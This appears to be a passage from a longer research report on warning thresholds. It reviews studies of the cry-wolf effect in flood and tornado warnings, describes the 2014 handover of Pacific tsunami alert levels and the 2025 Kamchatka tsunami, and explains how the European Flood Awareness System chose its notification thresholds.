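Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the performance of a flood early warning system affect casualties*, studied the 2018 floods in western Japan. Across 127 municipalities, a higher false alarm ratio was associated with more deaths, more injuries and greater property losses. The evidence is weaker than the number of municipalities suggests, because the Japanese weather agency had published its ratios only for whole prefectures, so the 127 municipalities had just four different values among them. Any other difference between the four prefectures could have produced the pattern. The ratios were also calculated from the 2018 floods themselves, and Kotani and colleagues assumed that earlier warnings had performed similarly.

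Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 people in Kyushu, a flood-prone region in south-west Japan. People's perceptions of how common false alarms were had no significant link to the actual false alarm ratio, but those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among people who felt pleased or at ease when a flood did not come. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* covers 419 residents of Chiba, near Tokyo, after a heavy rain warning in 2023. Perceived false alarms had no significant effect on any protective action, but a modest effect could easily have gone undetected in a sample this small.

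There is less evidence on tsunamis and cyclones. Kotani and colleagues report that Katada and Murasawa surveyed Japanese residents who had received a tsunami warning after the 2006 Kuril Islands earthquake, and found that a single false alarm could reduce people's intention to evacuate next time. For hurricanes, Trainor and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter that found no cry-wolf effect.

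### Why the results conflict

Some researchers used the actual false alarm ratio and others asked people what they thought it was.

| Study | Hazard | Where the actual ratio is higher | Where people perceive a higher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | US tornadoes | More deaths and injuries | Not studied |
| Trainor and colleagues | US tornadoes | Less protective action | No significant effect |
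| Lim and colleagues | US tornadoes | No significant effect | More protective action |
| Kotani and colleagues | Japanese floods | More deaths, injuries and property losses | Not studied |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Japanese floods | No significant link to perceived ratio | Less evacuation |
| *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* | Japanese heavy rain | Not studied | No significant effect |

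The two ratios differ partly because people and forecasters count false alarms differently. Japan issues flood warnings for whole municipalities, but Watanabe and colleagues suggest that residents may judge them by what happens near their own homes. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of an event that did not happen, 35% described a warning without just cause, and 7% described a siren test or malfunction.

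The direction of cause is also unclear in surveys. People who take shelter after every warning have more reason to notice when nothing happens, which could explain why Lim and colleagues found that people who perceived more false alarms took more action.

The null result for the actual false alarm ratio is weaker evidence than the large sample suggests. Counties had received only about a dozen tornado warnings on average over five years, so each county's ratio was a rough estimate. Nearly all participants lived in counties with a high ratio, and about 30% lived where every warning had been false. Both problems make an effect hard to detect.

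Together, the studies make a modest cry-wolf effect plausible but don't establish its size. The estimate from Trainor and colleagues for any protective action gives a rough idea of what the effect could mean for country A. If 90% of people heed alerts at the 40% threshold, the estimate implies that about 85% would heed them at the 10% threshold. A would then pay 320 at the 10% threshold and 360 at the 40% threshold, so it would still choose the lower one.

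But 90% may be too optimistic. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports that 40% of residents did not comply with mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, despite a warning of "certain death". If only 60% of people follow alerts at the 40% threshold, about 48% would do so at the 10% threshold. A would then pay 420 at the 40% threshold and 415 at the 10% threshold, which is nearly the same. The steeper estimate for taking shelter would make the higher threshold the better choice. The size of the false-alarm effect therefore matters most in countries where many people already ignore warnings.

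### Missed events also affect trust

An authority can raise its threshold to protect its credibility, but it will then miss more events. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people in tornado-prone parts of the United States. Where false alarms or missed tornadoes were more common, residents perceived more of them. People who perceived more of either trusted the National Weather Service less, and those with less trust said they were less willing to act on future warnings. The study did not observe their actual behaviour.

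Kotani and colleagues describe a 2001 survey by Okumura and colleagues that found a different result after landslides in Hiroshima. A false alarm lowered residents' estimate of the chance that harm would follow an evacuation advisory, but a missed event raised it. This may be compatible with the earlier finding, because a missed disaster can damage trust in the forecaster while making people more afraid of the hazard.

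Frequent warnings can also lead people to take silence as a sign of safety. In an experiment by Oikawa and Katada, also described by Kotani and colleagues, frequent warnings raised evacuation rates at first, but the advantage faded. Participants who were used to frequent advisories also tended to stay put when none came. A low threshold may therefore make any disasters the system still misses more dangerous.

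In May 2011 a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, despite timely and accurate warnings. The National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Forecasters then tried harder to avoid false alarms. The national false alarm ratio fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, but forecasters also detected fewer tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties about equally. They concluded that the service could not reduce casualties by accepting a higher false alarm ratio in return for a higher detection rate, or the reverse.

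### What false alarms cost the people who obey them

A tornado warning usually means sheltering in place, which disrupts people's lives little. A flood or tsunami warning may mean leaving home. The Society for Risk Analysis lists travel expenses, dangerous roads and looting among the reasons residents give for staying. Households that live on daily wages also lose their income if they leave.

Suppose each alert in country A costs such a household one day's pay. Over the 1,000 days, a household that obeys every alert loses 64 days' pay to false alarms at the 10% threshold and 16 days' pay at the 40% threshold. A salaried household with paid leave might lose almost nothing at either threshold. A national cost-loss ratio averages over both kinds of household, so a threshold that is right for the country can still put much of its cost on the poor.

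Ignoring an alert may also be a sensible decision. If acting costs a household 5 and saves it 10 in a flood, it should act only when the chance of a flood is above 50%. At the 10% threshold, 36% of alerts are followed by a flood, so the household would do better to ignore them. At the 40% threshold, 60% are, so it should act. In a survey, ignoring the alerts at the 10% threshold would look like the cry-wolf effect, even though the household trusts the forecaster completely.

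If warnings stated the probability, this household could ignore the 20% days and leave on the 60% days. This may partly explain why probabilities helped LeClerc and Joslyn's students. Roulston and Smith conclude that forecasters should issue only probabilities unless they are willing to state and defend their assumptions about users' costs and tolerance of false alarms.

Knowing the probability of a flood does not help a family that cannot afford to leave. The family's cost-loss ratio may be low because a flood may destroy everything it owns, but it still needs the bus fare today. Guarding homes and compensating people for lost wages would justify a lower threshold by making evacuation less expensive, as would providing buses and shelters.

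False alarms can also cause anxiety. After repeated false alarms from the siren in Carnation, Washington, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. She leaves town every Wednesday because the sound makes her anxious. Most people's reactions seem milder. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, relief and gratitude rose after false tornado alarms, and anger did not change significantly.

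### What other countries can take from this evidence

The casualty studies and surveys above come from the United States and Japan, both rich countries with established weather services. None measured how people in low-income countries respond to repeated false alarms. The American figures should not be used as the compliance rate for a cyclone warning in Mozambique or a flood warning in Bangladesh, where the protective action, its cost and people's ability to take it differ.

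The reasoning about the burden of obeying carries over. People should tolerate fewer false alarms when obeying is harder, so compliance may fall faster for evacuations than for tornado sheltering. Reducing false alarms will not help much where people cannot act at all. The benefit of explaining uncertainty may also carry over, but a student reading a probability on a screen is in a very different situation from someone hearing a siren. Watanabe and colleagues suggest calling a false alarm a "practice swing" instead of a "swing and a miss", baseball terms that are familiar in Japan. Other countries would need their own wording.

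A shared provider cannot use one compliance rate for all its members, which is another reason for separate thresholds. A national authority could estimate its own rate by asking a sample of people, soon after each alert, whether they received it and what they did. To learn how compliance changes, it would need to survey people after both correct alerts and false alarms, and at more than one threshold.

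*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, but when the two conflicted, they tended to follow whichever gave the higher level of warning. If people do the same in a real emergency, an AI provider that warns the public directly and uses a lower threshold than the national authority will in effect set the threshold for the public, even when the authority decides not to warn.

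## What changed when Pacific countries took over their own tsunami alert levels?

Until 1 October 2014, a US centre in Hawaii assigned tsunami alert levels to other Pacific countries, and these could conflict with the levels the countries chose for themselves. Since then, the centre has sent wave forecasts instead, and each national authority uses them to set its own alert level.

### The old alerts from Hawaii

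The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (PTWC), part of the US weather service, has served other countries since 1965. Governments set up the wider system after the 1960 Chile earthquake, whose tsunami killed people as far away as Japan. They run it through a coordination group under UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC). *Tsunami Coastal Assessment Tool* (Kong, von Hillebrandt-Andrade and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 the centre served 46 countries in the Pacific and 49 in the Caribbean.

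UNESCO/IOC's *User's Guide for the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center Enhanced Products* (2014) describes the old method. The centre estimated the position and magnitude of a large undersea earthquake and used them to decide how far the alert reached. For the largest earthquakes, it put coasts less than three hours from the first wave under a "warning" and coasts three to six hours away under a "watch". As the wave crossed the ocean, watches became warnings unless the centre cancelled the alert.

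A warning meant that dangerous waves were possible, and for every country the centre defined these as waves at least one metre above the tide. The bulletins contained no wave-height forecasts, so the centre had to infer the danger from the earthquake's magnitude and its distance from the coast. The rules set no explicit probability threshold, but the implied one was low, since a warning required only that a one-metre wave be possible.

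The three-hour limit came from Hawaii, whose emergency agency needed that long to evacuate all the state's coasts. Hawaii's evacuation time therefore helped determine when a warning began in Chile or Fiji.

These rules produced many false alarms. UNESCO/IOC calls them "extremely conservative" and reports that most places under a warning did not experience a destructive tsunami. McCreery and Kong (2014), in *PTWC New Enhanced Products for Pacific countries*, list six Pacific warnings between January 2013 and May 2014. For one near the Solomon Islands on 12 April 2014, the centre put the magnitude at 8.3, while the US Geological Survey's figure was 7.6. The centre cancelled the warning after 81 minutes. McCreery directed the centre, so this criticism of its procedures comes from an insider.

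Alert levels could also conflict, because a national tsunami centre could assess an earthquake and choose a lower level than the one Hawaii had assigned to its country. UNESCO/IOC reports that these conflicts caused confusion, and it based the reform on the principle that each sovereign country is responsible for the safety of its own population.

### How the members agreed on the change

The coordination group began the reform at its 2007 session. In 2009 it set up a task team to collect members' views, and in May 2011 it approved the centre's proposal for new messages. A Pacific-wide exercise that November introduced them to the countries, whose comments shaped the final version. From April 2013 the centre sent the new messages alongside the old ones so national staff could practise. Member states approved the final version in September 2013, and the group's steering committee confirmed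 the date in July 2014.

The process took seven years and required the consensus of all member states. Much of that time went into training, because countries that had relied on Hawaii's warnings now needed their own procedures for issuing them. The agreement covered who sets the alert level and did not require members to agree on a common one.

The United States announced in *Changes to the Tsunami Threat Message* (McCreery, 2014) that the Pacific message would no longer use "watch" and "warning", and gave the member states' request as the reason. Hawaii and US territories such as Guam still get watches and warnings from the centre, because it acts as part of the national authority there.

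The legal change was small for New Zealand, which had its own experts. On the day of the switch, the Ministry of Civil Defence & Emergency Management's *Changes to Pacific Tsunami Warning Centre messages* (2014) said that only the ministry's messages had ever been official in New Zealand. It said the centre's messages trigger a national response, to which New Zealand's own scientists add their assessment. The ministry also decides when to cancel a warning, because the centre now ends an event with a "final threat message" instead of a cancellation.

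### What a threat message contains

The first message still goes out about ten minutes after an earthquake, before anyone can forecast the waves. If the earthquake is shallow, undersea and at least magnitude 7.1, the centre names the coasts under possible threat. These are the coasts within 300 kilometres of the earthquake for magnitudes of 7.1 to 7.5, within 1,000 kilometres for 7.6 to 7.8, and within three hours of wave travel for anything larger. These rules resemble the old ones, so countries near an earthquake still depend on a common threshold in the first half hour.

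About 25 minutes after an earthquake, seismologists can usually estimate how the fault moved. The centre feeds this estimate into a computer model that calculates the waves across the ocean. If waves on any coast are likely to exceed 0.3 metres, the centre sends a second threat message about 40 minutes after the earthquake. In it, the centre sorts coasts into four bands by wave height: under 0.3 metres, 0.3 to 1 metre, 1 to 3 metres, and over 3 metres. Each message carries a notice that it is for information only and that national authorities will determine the alert level.

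The public can read the text message. Detailed maps and statistics go by email only to each country's tsunami warning focal point, the office its government has chosen to receive them (McCreery, 2014, *International Tsunami Graphical and Statistical Forecast Products for the Pacific Basin*). Member states wanted this restriction because they feared the public would misread the maps.

The forecast gives a wave height without a probability, so a national authority can choose the height that triggers an alert but has no clear way to set how likely that height must be. The authority also has to decide which forecast height to use. On its overview map, the centre colours each stretch of coast by the highest forecast for that stretch. In a practice scenario with a magnitude 8.6 earthquake near the Kuril Islands, the highest coastal forecast for the Society Islands in French Polynesia was 4.4 metres,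 which falls in the top band and suggests a maximum evacuation. But the median across 35 points was 1.9 metres, which falls in the band below.

The choice matters even more on atolls. The centre estimates the height at the coast from the height offshore using Green's law:

coastal height = offshore height × (offshore depth / coastal depth)^¼

The formula uses a coastal depth of one metre, so a wave 0.5 metres high in water 1,000 metres deep becomes about 2.8 metres high at the coast. It assumes a long, straight shore and exaggerates the height on small islands. In the same scenario, the forecast for Wake Island, an atoll in the central Pacific, was 5.8 metres at the coast and just under 1 metre offshore. UNESCO/IOC advises that a figure between the two may be more appropriate for small islands, but for Wake Island that range runs from a wave that may only require clearing the beaches to a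 major tsunami.

### The suggested criteria tables

UNESCO/IOC's guide also includes tables that a country can use to turn a forecast into an alert. The fuller version works as follows.

| Forecast wave height | First wave in under 3 hours | In 3 to 6 hours | In over 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m or more | Warning: evacuate the threatened coast | Watch: prepare to evacuate | Information only |
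| 0.3 to 1 m | Advisory: clear beaches and harbours | Watch: prepare to evacuate | Information only |
| Under 0.3 m | Information only | Information only | Information only |

The simpler version drops the middle row and treats everything under one metre as information. UNESCO/IOC suggests the extra level because laboratory tests and damage surveys show that water only tens of centimetres deep can be dangerous. The advisory level gives a country two hazard thresholds, one for clearing beaches and one for evacuating towns.

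Countries may change any of these numbers. The guide encourages them to replace the three hours with their own evacuation time, to use different thresholds for earthquakes in different places, and to consider warning below magnitude 7.1 where local tsunami history justifies it.

Each country now has the authority to set its own threshold, but a country that adopts the simpler table unchanged keeps the one-metre threshold that the centre used before the reform, which reflects Hawaii's evacuation time.

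### Countries without a staffed warning centre

Every member needs a focal point that can receive a message at any hour. It must be an office or duty post, not a named person. It need not be the national tsunami centre, so a small state can give the job to an office already staffed at night.

That office does not need to be able to model waves. According to *National TWC SOPs* (Kong and McCreery, 2014), duty staff can choose the alert level from the public text message alone, by looking up the forecast height in a table officials agreed in advance. They then fill in a prepared template and send it to the disaster office. Because the text does not show which parts of a coast the wave threatens, UNESCO/IOC advises a country that uses only the text to put its whole territory under a warning, so the countries with the fewest staff are likely to have the broadest false alarms.

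A 2014 draft plan for the Marshall Islands describes the response to a tsunami that arrives after eight hours. The weather office in Majuro, the capital, gets the first message within ten minutes. After half an hour the forecast is three feet (0.9 metres), just below the suggested threshold for a full evacuation, and a later update raises it to four feet (1.2 metres). The office recommends a watch at two hours and a warning at five hours, and the disaster office orders people to leave 15 minutes later. The biggest gap in the plan was that it left uncertain whether the weather office had the authority to issue the alerts itself.

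A local tsunami can arrive before anyone reads the message. UNESCO/IOC tells countries at risk of a local tsunami to teach people to leave the coast as soon as they feel a strong or long earthquake. It also recommends delegating authority in writing so that the duty officer can issue a warning without waiting for a committee.

### Three providers in the Indian Ocean

The Indian Ocean got its own system after the 2004 tsunami. PTWC provided an interim service there from 2005 to 2012, when centres in Australia, India and Indonesia took over. As in the Pacific, the providers forecast the threat and national authorities issue the warnings. UNESCO/IOC's *Tsunami Watch Operations* (2016) describes the regional services as parts of one global system.

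The main difference is that a country on the Indian Ocean can compare several forecasts. If the three centres predict waves of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4 metres for the same coast and the national threshold is one metre, a country that warns when any forecast reaches the threshold will issue a warning, and a country that waits for all three will not. The first rule works much like a lower probability threshold. A country could also follow one preferred provider and use the others as backups, which is simpler but ignores some information. Having three providers protects members against the failure of one centre, but each national authority has to decide in advance what to do when the forecasts disagree.

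### The test of July 2025

The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka on 29 July 2025 (30 July in Russia and Japan) tested the Pacific arrangement across the whole ocean. According to McCreery's *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP*, the centre issued its first message just under ten minutes after the earthquake, estimating the magnitude at 8.0 and naming only Russia and Japan. At 52 minutes, its second message raised the estimate to 8.7 and included wave forecasts for the north-west Pacific. The centre issued a forecast for the entire ocean at an hour and 43 minutes.

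The early magnitude error was large. UNESCO/IOC's guide gives a rule of thumb that each increase of 0.2 in magnitude doubles the forecast wave height, so going from 8.0 to 8.7 would make the waves about 11 times higher. Countries near the source had to act on the early estimate, while those farther away could wait for a better forecast.

The table shows what three places decided and what reached them.

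| Place | Who chose the alert | Highest alert | People told to leave | Largest waves reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan Meteorological Agency | Warning for the Pacific coast from Hokkaido to Wakayama | About 2 million | 1.3 m |
| Chile | Navy's oceanographic service and a national disaster committee | Warning for nearly the whole mainland coast | Hundreds of thousands | About 2.5 m |
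| Hawaii | PTWC | Warning for the whole state | Everyone in the standard evacuation zones | 1.7 m |

The counts of people affected are rough. *The 2025 Kamchatka tsunami and the power of preparedness* (Baker, Pronina and colleagues) reports that Japan evacuated more than 1.9 million people, while *A closer look at the Kamchatka tsunami* (Dengler, 2025) describes warnings to more than two million. The figures probably count people told to leave, and fewer may have left.

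#### Japan

Japan's agency, which issues its own warnings, had only about two hours before the waves arrived. It expected waves of up to three metres. One port, Kuji, recorded 1.3 metres, but most other readings were between 20 and 80 centimetres. The warning was a hit if the whole warned coast counts as one area, but a false alarm for most towns if each is counted separately.

During the evacuation, one woman died when her car went over a cliff on the way to higher ground, and 21 people were injured or suffered heat illness in temperatures of up to 40 °C. Dengler, an emeritus professor of geology in California, attributes the haste to the short lead time, the high first estimates and memories of the 2011 tsunami. The agency lowered its warnings to advisories that night. With so little time, a threshold high enough to avoid the false alarms could also have left people on the beach if a much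 larger wave had come.

#### Chile

Chile had most of a day to decide on its alert levels. Its navy first issued a preliminary warning for three regions and a "caution" for the rest of the coast, according to MercoPress' *Tsunami warnings triggered all across Pacific Ocean* (2025). After the national disaster committee met, Chile extended the warning from Arica in the far north to Los Lagos in the south.

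The extension looks justified in at least one place. The first warning covered three regions but not Maule, where the sea rose 2.4 metres at Boyeruca, more than twice the suggested threshold for evacuation. Coquimbo, which the first warning did cover, recorded 1.2 metres. By early on 31 July, Chile had lowered the alert to "precaution" along most of the coast, which ended the mass evacuations, but kept the full alert in O'Higgins (MercoPress, 2025). Such region-by-region decisions would have been difficult under the old system, which gave no wave heights.

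#### Hawaii and California

Hawaii kept the older arrangement, in which PTWC assigns the alert. According to *29 July 2025 Kamchatka Tsunami* (McCreery, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025), the centre issued a watch eight minutes after the earthquake and a warning about 70 minutes later, when the first waves were still more than four hours away. The waves peaked at 1.7 metres in Hawaii, above the one-metre threshold, so the warning was correct.

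Over-warning still occurred in Honolulu. The city's emergency department found that people who did not need to move had joined the traffic, and that many residents and responders did not understand the city's two evacuation zones. Statewide phone alerts also meant that fewer people received the city's more precise instructions about who should go.

*The Kamchatka tsunami from a U.S. perspective* (Dengler, 2025) describes a similar problem in northern California, where another US centre sets the alerts. That centre must use one alert level for each stretch of coast between fixed points. Its models forecast waves of up to five feet (1.5 metres) at the town of Trinidad, so it put all of Humboldt County under a warning, although most of the county was unlikely to see more than a foot (0.3 metres). Every phone in the county received a message that included "You are in danger". Many tourists blocked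 roads as they fled places that were never at risk, while some people who should have left did not. A country that sets its own threshold can still over-warn if each alert covers too large an area.

#### The island states

Tonga told people in threatened areas to evacuate, Fiji declared a tsunami watch for low-lying coasts, and the Cook Islands said there was no immediate threat but that they were monitoring the situation. The three countries probably did not all decide at the same time or from the same version of the forecast, so their choices do not show exactly how their thresholds differ. But each could set its own alert level without having to contradict a "warning" from Hawaii.

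New Zealand issued an advisory about strong currents and surges around its whole coast and later extended it by a day. The *Summary of TEP and National Controller Discussions Kamchatka Earthquake and Tsunami* reports that scientists on the country's tsunami panel sent forecast maps and briefed the national controller, the official in charge of the response, by phone. The earthquake commission recommended a similar division of work after L'Aquila.

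#### Did the reform reduce over-warning?

UNESCO/IOC expected the 2014 forecasts to "significantly reduce over-warning", but nobody has published a count of false alarms before and after the change that would show whether they did. The Kamchatka tsunami provides some evidence that they did, because the centre forecast waves of one to three metres for the Solomon Islands and no more than 30 centimetres for Tuvalu, Vanuatu and South Korea. Under the old rules, the centre would have extended watches and warnings across the ocean with the wave until it cancelled them, and its bulletins would not have included forecast heights for each country.

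Dengler judges that the system performed very well overall, since the waves themselves killed nobody. Baker and colleagues write that it "saved countless lives", but they don't estimate how many people would have died without it. They work with the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, which supports tsunami preparedness. The highest waves also struck uninhabited coasts, and the town of Severo-Kurilsk had moved to higher ground after a tsunami destroyed it in 1952.

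The centre's threshold also helps determine when island governments receive insurance payments, and the reform did not give members control over this. Dengler describes the Pacific Catastrophe Risk Insurance Company, a donor-backed scheme that pays island governments as soon as the centre sends a threat message covering their shores, provided they respond appropriately. Because the payment offsets the cost of evacuating, a government can afford to act at a lower probability of a tsunami. A government that responds to a threat the centre's message does not cover, perhaps because it knows that a harbour amplifies small waves, would not qualify for a payment on the same terms.

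## How did Europe's shared flood system choose one rule for all its members?

The Pacific reform let each country choose the wave height that triggers its alert, but the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) has kept the same hazard and probability thresholds for every member. These thresholds apply only to emails to agencies, so each national authority still decides whether to warn its public.

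### Who runs EFAS and who its partners are

After severe floods in central Europe in 2002, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) developed EFAS with national weather and river services. In 2012 it became operational as part of Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme. Sprokkereef (2026), a Dutch forecaster and EFAS duty officer, describes how the work is divided in *European Flood Awareness System Flash Flood Products*. The JRC manages the contracts and coordinates scientific development, and ECMWF runs the forecasts. A consortium of Swedish, Dutch and Slovak agencies analyses the results every day and notifies the partners. Two other centres collect river and weather data.

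EFAS partners are national, regional or local authorities that have a legal duty to forecast floods or a national role in managing flood risk. Membership is free and open to countries outside the EU. Each partner signs an agreement, receives all the real-time forecasts and may vote at the annual partners' meeting. Mazzetti and Prudhomme report in *Major upgrade for European flood forecasts* that by 2018 EFAS covered 57 countries and served more than 70 agencies.

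EFAS sends its warnings to agencies because the EU intended it to complement national forecasts. If it also warned the public, its messages could contradict national ones, as the alert levels from Hawaii did. National services also have better information about the next two days. One early partner told the JRC that it relied on its own forecasts for the first 48 hours and used EFAS as an indication of what might follow. So formal notifications cover only floods forecast to start more than two days ahead. EFAS sends one notification for each event, and ECMWF expects the partner to track the flood from then on.

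### Why the thresholds come from simulated rivers

EFAS needs a 5-year flow for every river it covers. It takes this from LISFLOOD, its own river model, not from river gauges. Before each major release, developers run LISFLOOD on about three decades of measured weather and calculate the flows that the simulated rivers reach once in 1.5, 2, 5 and 20 years on average. EFAS then compares its forecasts with these flows.

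Taking thresholds from the model's own long simulation cancels some of its errors. Suppose a river's true 5-year flow is 1,000 cubic metres per second, but LISFLOOD always simulates 30% too much water. The 5-year flow in its long simulation is then 1,300. If LISFLOOD forecasts 1,200, the real flow will be about 920, below the 5-year level. A threshold of 1,000 from a gauge would produce a false alarm, but the simulated threshold of 1,300 would not. Mazzetti and Prudhomme therefore argue that a poor match with measured flows does not necessarily mean poor flood forecasts. In the 2018 version, 57% of stations scored above 0.5 for this match in the test period, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

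The errors cancel only if they are similar in every flood. A Joint Research Centre report on EFAS's results in 2005 and 2006 found that the model simulated summer floods quite well but had difficulty with snowmelt floods. On a river where rain causes most floods, a 5-year threshold from the simulation could be about right for rain but too high for snowmelt, so EFAS would miss snowmelt floods.

Partners also have their own alert levels, which EFAS's thresholds may not match. In 2000 the simulated flow at Mâcon, in eastern France, exceeded EFAS's high alert level by about 300 cubic metres per second, while the measured flow stayed about 400 below the local alarm level. An EFAS notification therefore doesn't always mean that a partner's own alert level will be reached.

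### What the first partners wanted

In 2005, when EFAS was still a research project, its team sent full reports only about floods in catchments larger than 30,000 square kilometres, about the size of Belgium. ECMWF, which supplied some of the weather forecasts, had imposed this limit to avoid large numbers of false alarms on smaller rivers. The team also waited until a flood had appeared in three consecutive forecasts, 12 hours apart, which reduced false alarms but delayed the first report by a day.

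Most partners whose questionnaires the JRC analysed thought these rules were too cautious. The seven questionnaires were returned between July 2005 and June 2006. Six of the seven respondents wanted earlier reports even if this meant more false alarms, and six also opposed waiting until the German and ECMWF weather forecasts both pointed to a flood. One partner wrote of false alarms, "If nothing happens, no damage is done." Several wanted to receive the daily results unfiltered and decide for themselves which alerts were real.

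There were only seven replies, but the cost-loss rule supports the respondents' preference for earlier, less certain reports. An EFAS report took a few forecasters some time and might lead them to monitor a river more closely or change the weekend duty roster. It did not oblige anyone to evacuate a town. One partner added that alerts would stop being useful if they came every day.

The partners' experience also changed who received the reports. At first the team wrote only to authorities in areas where it forecast high water. In spring 2006, authorities downstream on the Elbe would have heard five days earlier if they had received the first report sent to the Czech authorities. The team then began writing to every partner along an affected river. Some partners had also asked to hear about floods that did not qualify for a full report, and a partners' meeting in January 2006 accepted the use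 of informal emails for these.

### The change of 2024

By 2020 the minimum catchment area for a formal notification had fallen to 2,000 square kilometres, but partners still had to wait for three consecutive forecasts, according to the European Environment Agency's *EFAS Notifications* (2020). In July 2024 ECMWF opened a new version of EFAS, with revised criteria, for testing and planned to launch it on 13 August.

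| Condition | Old rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard threshold | 5-year flow | 5-year flow |
| Probability threshold | 30% in either of two ensembles (ECMWF or COSMO) | 50% total probability across all weather inputs |
| Single forecasts | At least one of two must exceed the 5-year flow | Included in the total probability |
| Consecutive forecasts | Three | One |
| Smallest catchment | 2,000 km² | 1,000 km² |
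| Start of the flood | 2 to 10 days ahead | 2 to 7 days ahead |

The old 30% threshold and the current 50% threshold measure different things, so the increase does not by itself make the rule stricter. Suppose the total probability gives a weight of 60% to ECMWF's ensemble, 20% to COSMO's and 10% to each of two single forecasts. If 40% of ECMWF's runs, 30% of COSMO's and one single forecast exceed the 5-year flow three times in a row, the old rule triggers a notification. The current rule does not, because the total probability is only 40% (24 + 6 + 10).

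The current rule can also be faster. If a flood suddenly appears in 60% of ECMWF's runs, 50% of COSMO's and both single forecasts, the total is 66%. Partners now hear of it at once, whereas under the old rule they would have waited another day for two more forecasts to confirm it.

The real weights depend on past performance. ECMWF calculates a Brier score for each weather input, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better, and each input's weight is proportional to the inverse of its score raised to the seventh power, so an input with a 10% higher score gets only about half as much weight. ECMWF's own ensemble gets the largest weight, and its share grows for floods forecast further ahead.

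EFAS uses different probability thresholds for other messages. It sends an informal notification at a total probability of 40%, for example when the catchment is between 500 and 1,000 square kilometres or the flood is less than two days away. ECMWF notes that informal notifications can be more accurate than formal ones when the lead time is short. A "pre-tasking" email, which helps Copernicus prepare satellite mapping before a flood, requires more than 50% probability of a 20-year flood, generally within 24 to 36 hours. These thresholds follow the principle that more expensive actions need stronger evidence, but they are the same for every member.

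### The study behind the 50% threshold

In *A skill assessment of the European Flood Awareness System notifications* (2023), Casado Rodríguez, Carton De Wiart and colleagues looked for better notification criteria. They asked how to combine the weather inputs, whether waiting for three forecasts improved the results, and whether EFAS could include smaller catchments. They used forecasts for more than 2,300 river points from October 2020 to October 2022, a period that included the July 2021 floods in western Europe.

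The study compared the forecasts with 1,327 "observed" floods, which came from the LISFLOOD model rather than river gauges. The team ran the model on measured weather and counted a flood whenever the simulated flow exceeded the model's own 5-year level.

This definition works at every point, including those without reliable gauges, and is consistent with how EFAS sets its thresholds. But it mainly tests the weather forecasts and the notification rule, because the same river model, LISFLOOD, produces both the forecast and the "observation". If LISFLOOD cannot reproduce a real flood, the study does not count a miss. If it simulates a flood that never happened, a notification about that flood counts as a hit. The scores therefore probably overstate how often notifications match real floods.

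The study's published code, *EFAS skill assessment*, tests different probability thresholds, numbers of consecutive forecasts and ways of combining the weather inputs. It selects the criteria with the highest F-beta score (beta is 1 by default) for floods 60 hours ahead on catchments of at least 2,000 square kilometres. Optional settings can change the choice. One counts near misses as hits, so a forecast above the 5-year flow is correct even if the river fell just short of it. Another selects the rule whose precision and recall are closest together when several rules score almost equally.

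A default beta of 1 does not easily explain a threshold of 50%. For a calibrated forecast, the threshold that maximises the F1 score is half the maximum score, so it would reach 50% only if the forecast were perfect. This suggests that the total probabilities were too high, that the analysts used a lower beta, or that the way they counted events affected the result. A 50% threshold is high for an email that takes little time to read, and Casado Rodríguez reports in *EFAS meteorological inputs and flood notifications* that formal notifications are more likely to miss a flood than to raise a false alarm. However, partners can still look up lower probabilities on the EFAS website at any time.

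The study also calculated exploratory thresholds for different lead times and catchment sizes. These might help, because Casado Rodríguez found that notifications are more accurate for larger catchments and for floods that are closer in time. Separate thresholds for each country would be harder to estimate. There were 1,327 floods, fewer than 0.6 for each river point, so many countries would have only a handful. The number of independent floods is even smaller, because the analysts kept neighbouring points whose flows rise and fall together. A single flood that passes several such points counts several times, and rivers with many points have more influence on the common rule.

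### The flash-flood decision

Flash floods follow short, intense rain on small catchments, often too quickly for a notification two days ahead, so EFAS has a separate rule for them. It uses the 20 runs of the COSMO ensemble to calculate an index of how much water will run off the land upstream. EFAS notifies a partner when at least 30% of the runs (six of the 20) exceed the index's 5-year level and the event is forecast to start within 48 hours.

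When developers changed how they calculated the index for EFAS version 5, they had to check whether this rule still worked. ECMWF's published analysis covered forecasts for every day of 2022 and tested probability thresholds from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 points, for 2-year, 5-year and 20-year levels.

The analysts compiled a list of flash floods from three sources. Partners confirmed 42 events in replies to earlier notifications. Others came from FloodList.com, a website that records floods, and the LISFLOOD simulation. A notification counted as a hit if one of these events happened in the same administrative region on the same day.

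With beta at 1, the highest scores came from a 30% to 40% chance of exceeding the 2-year level or a 10% to 20% chance of exceeding the 5-year level, both lower than the existing rule. But partners had complained about the many false alarms, so the analysts recalculated the scores with beta at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which gives precision more weight. The best thresholds rose by about ten percentage points for floods one to two days ahead. They then counted hits, misses and false alarms for four options.

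| Option | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of the 2-year level | Among the highest | Rejected: too many false alarms |
| 40% chance of the 2-year level | Among the highest | Rejected: too many false alarms |
| 20% chance of the 5-year level | High | Rejected: too many false alarms |
| 30% chance of the 5-year level | Slightly lower | Kept: far fewer false alarms, but fewer hits and more misses |

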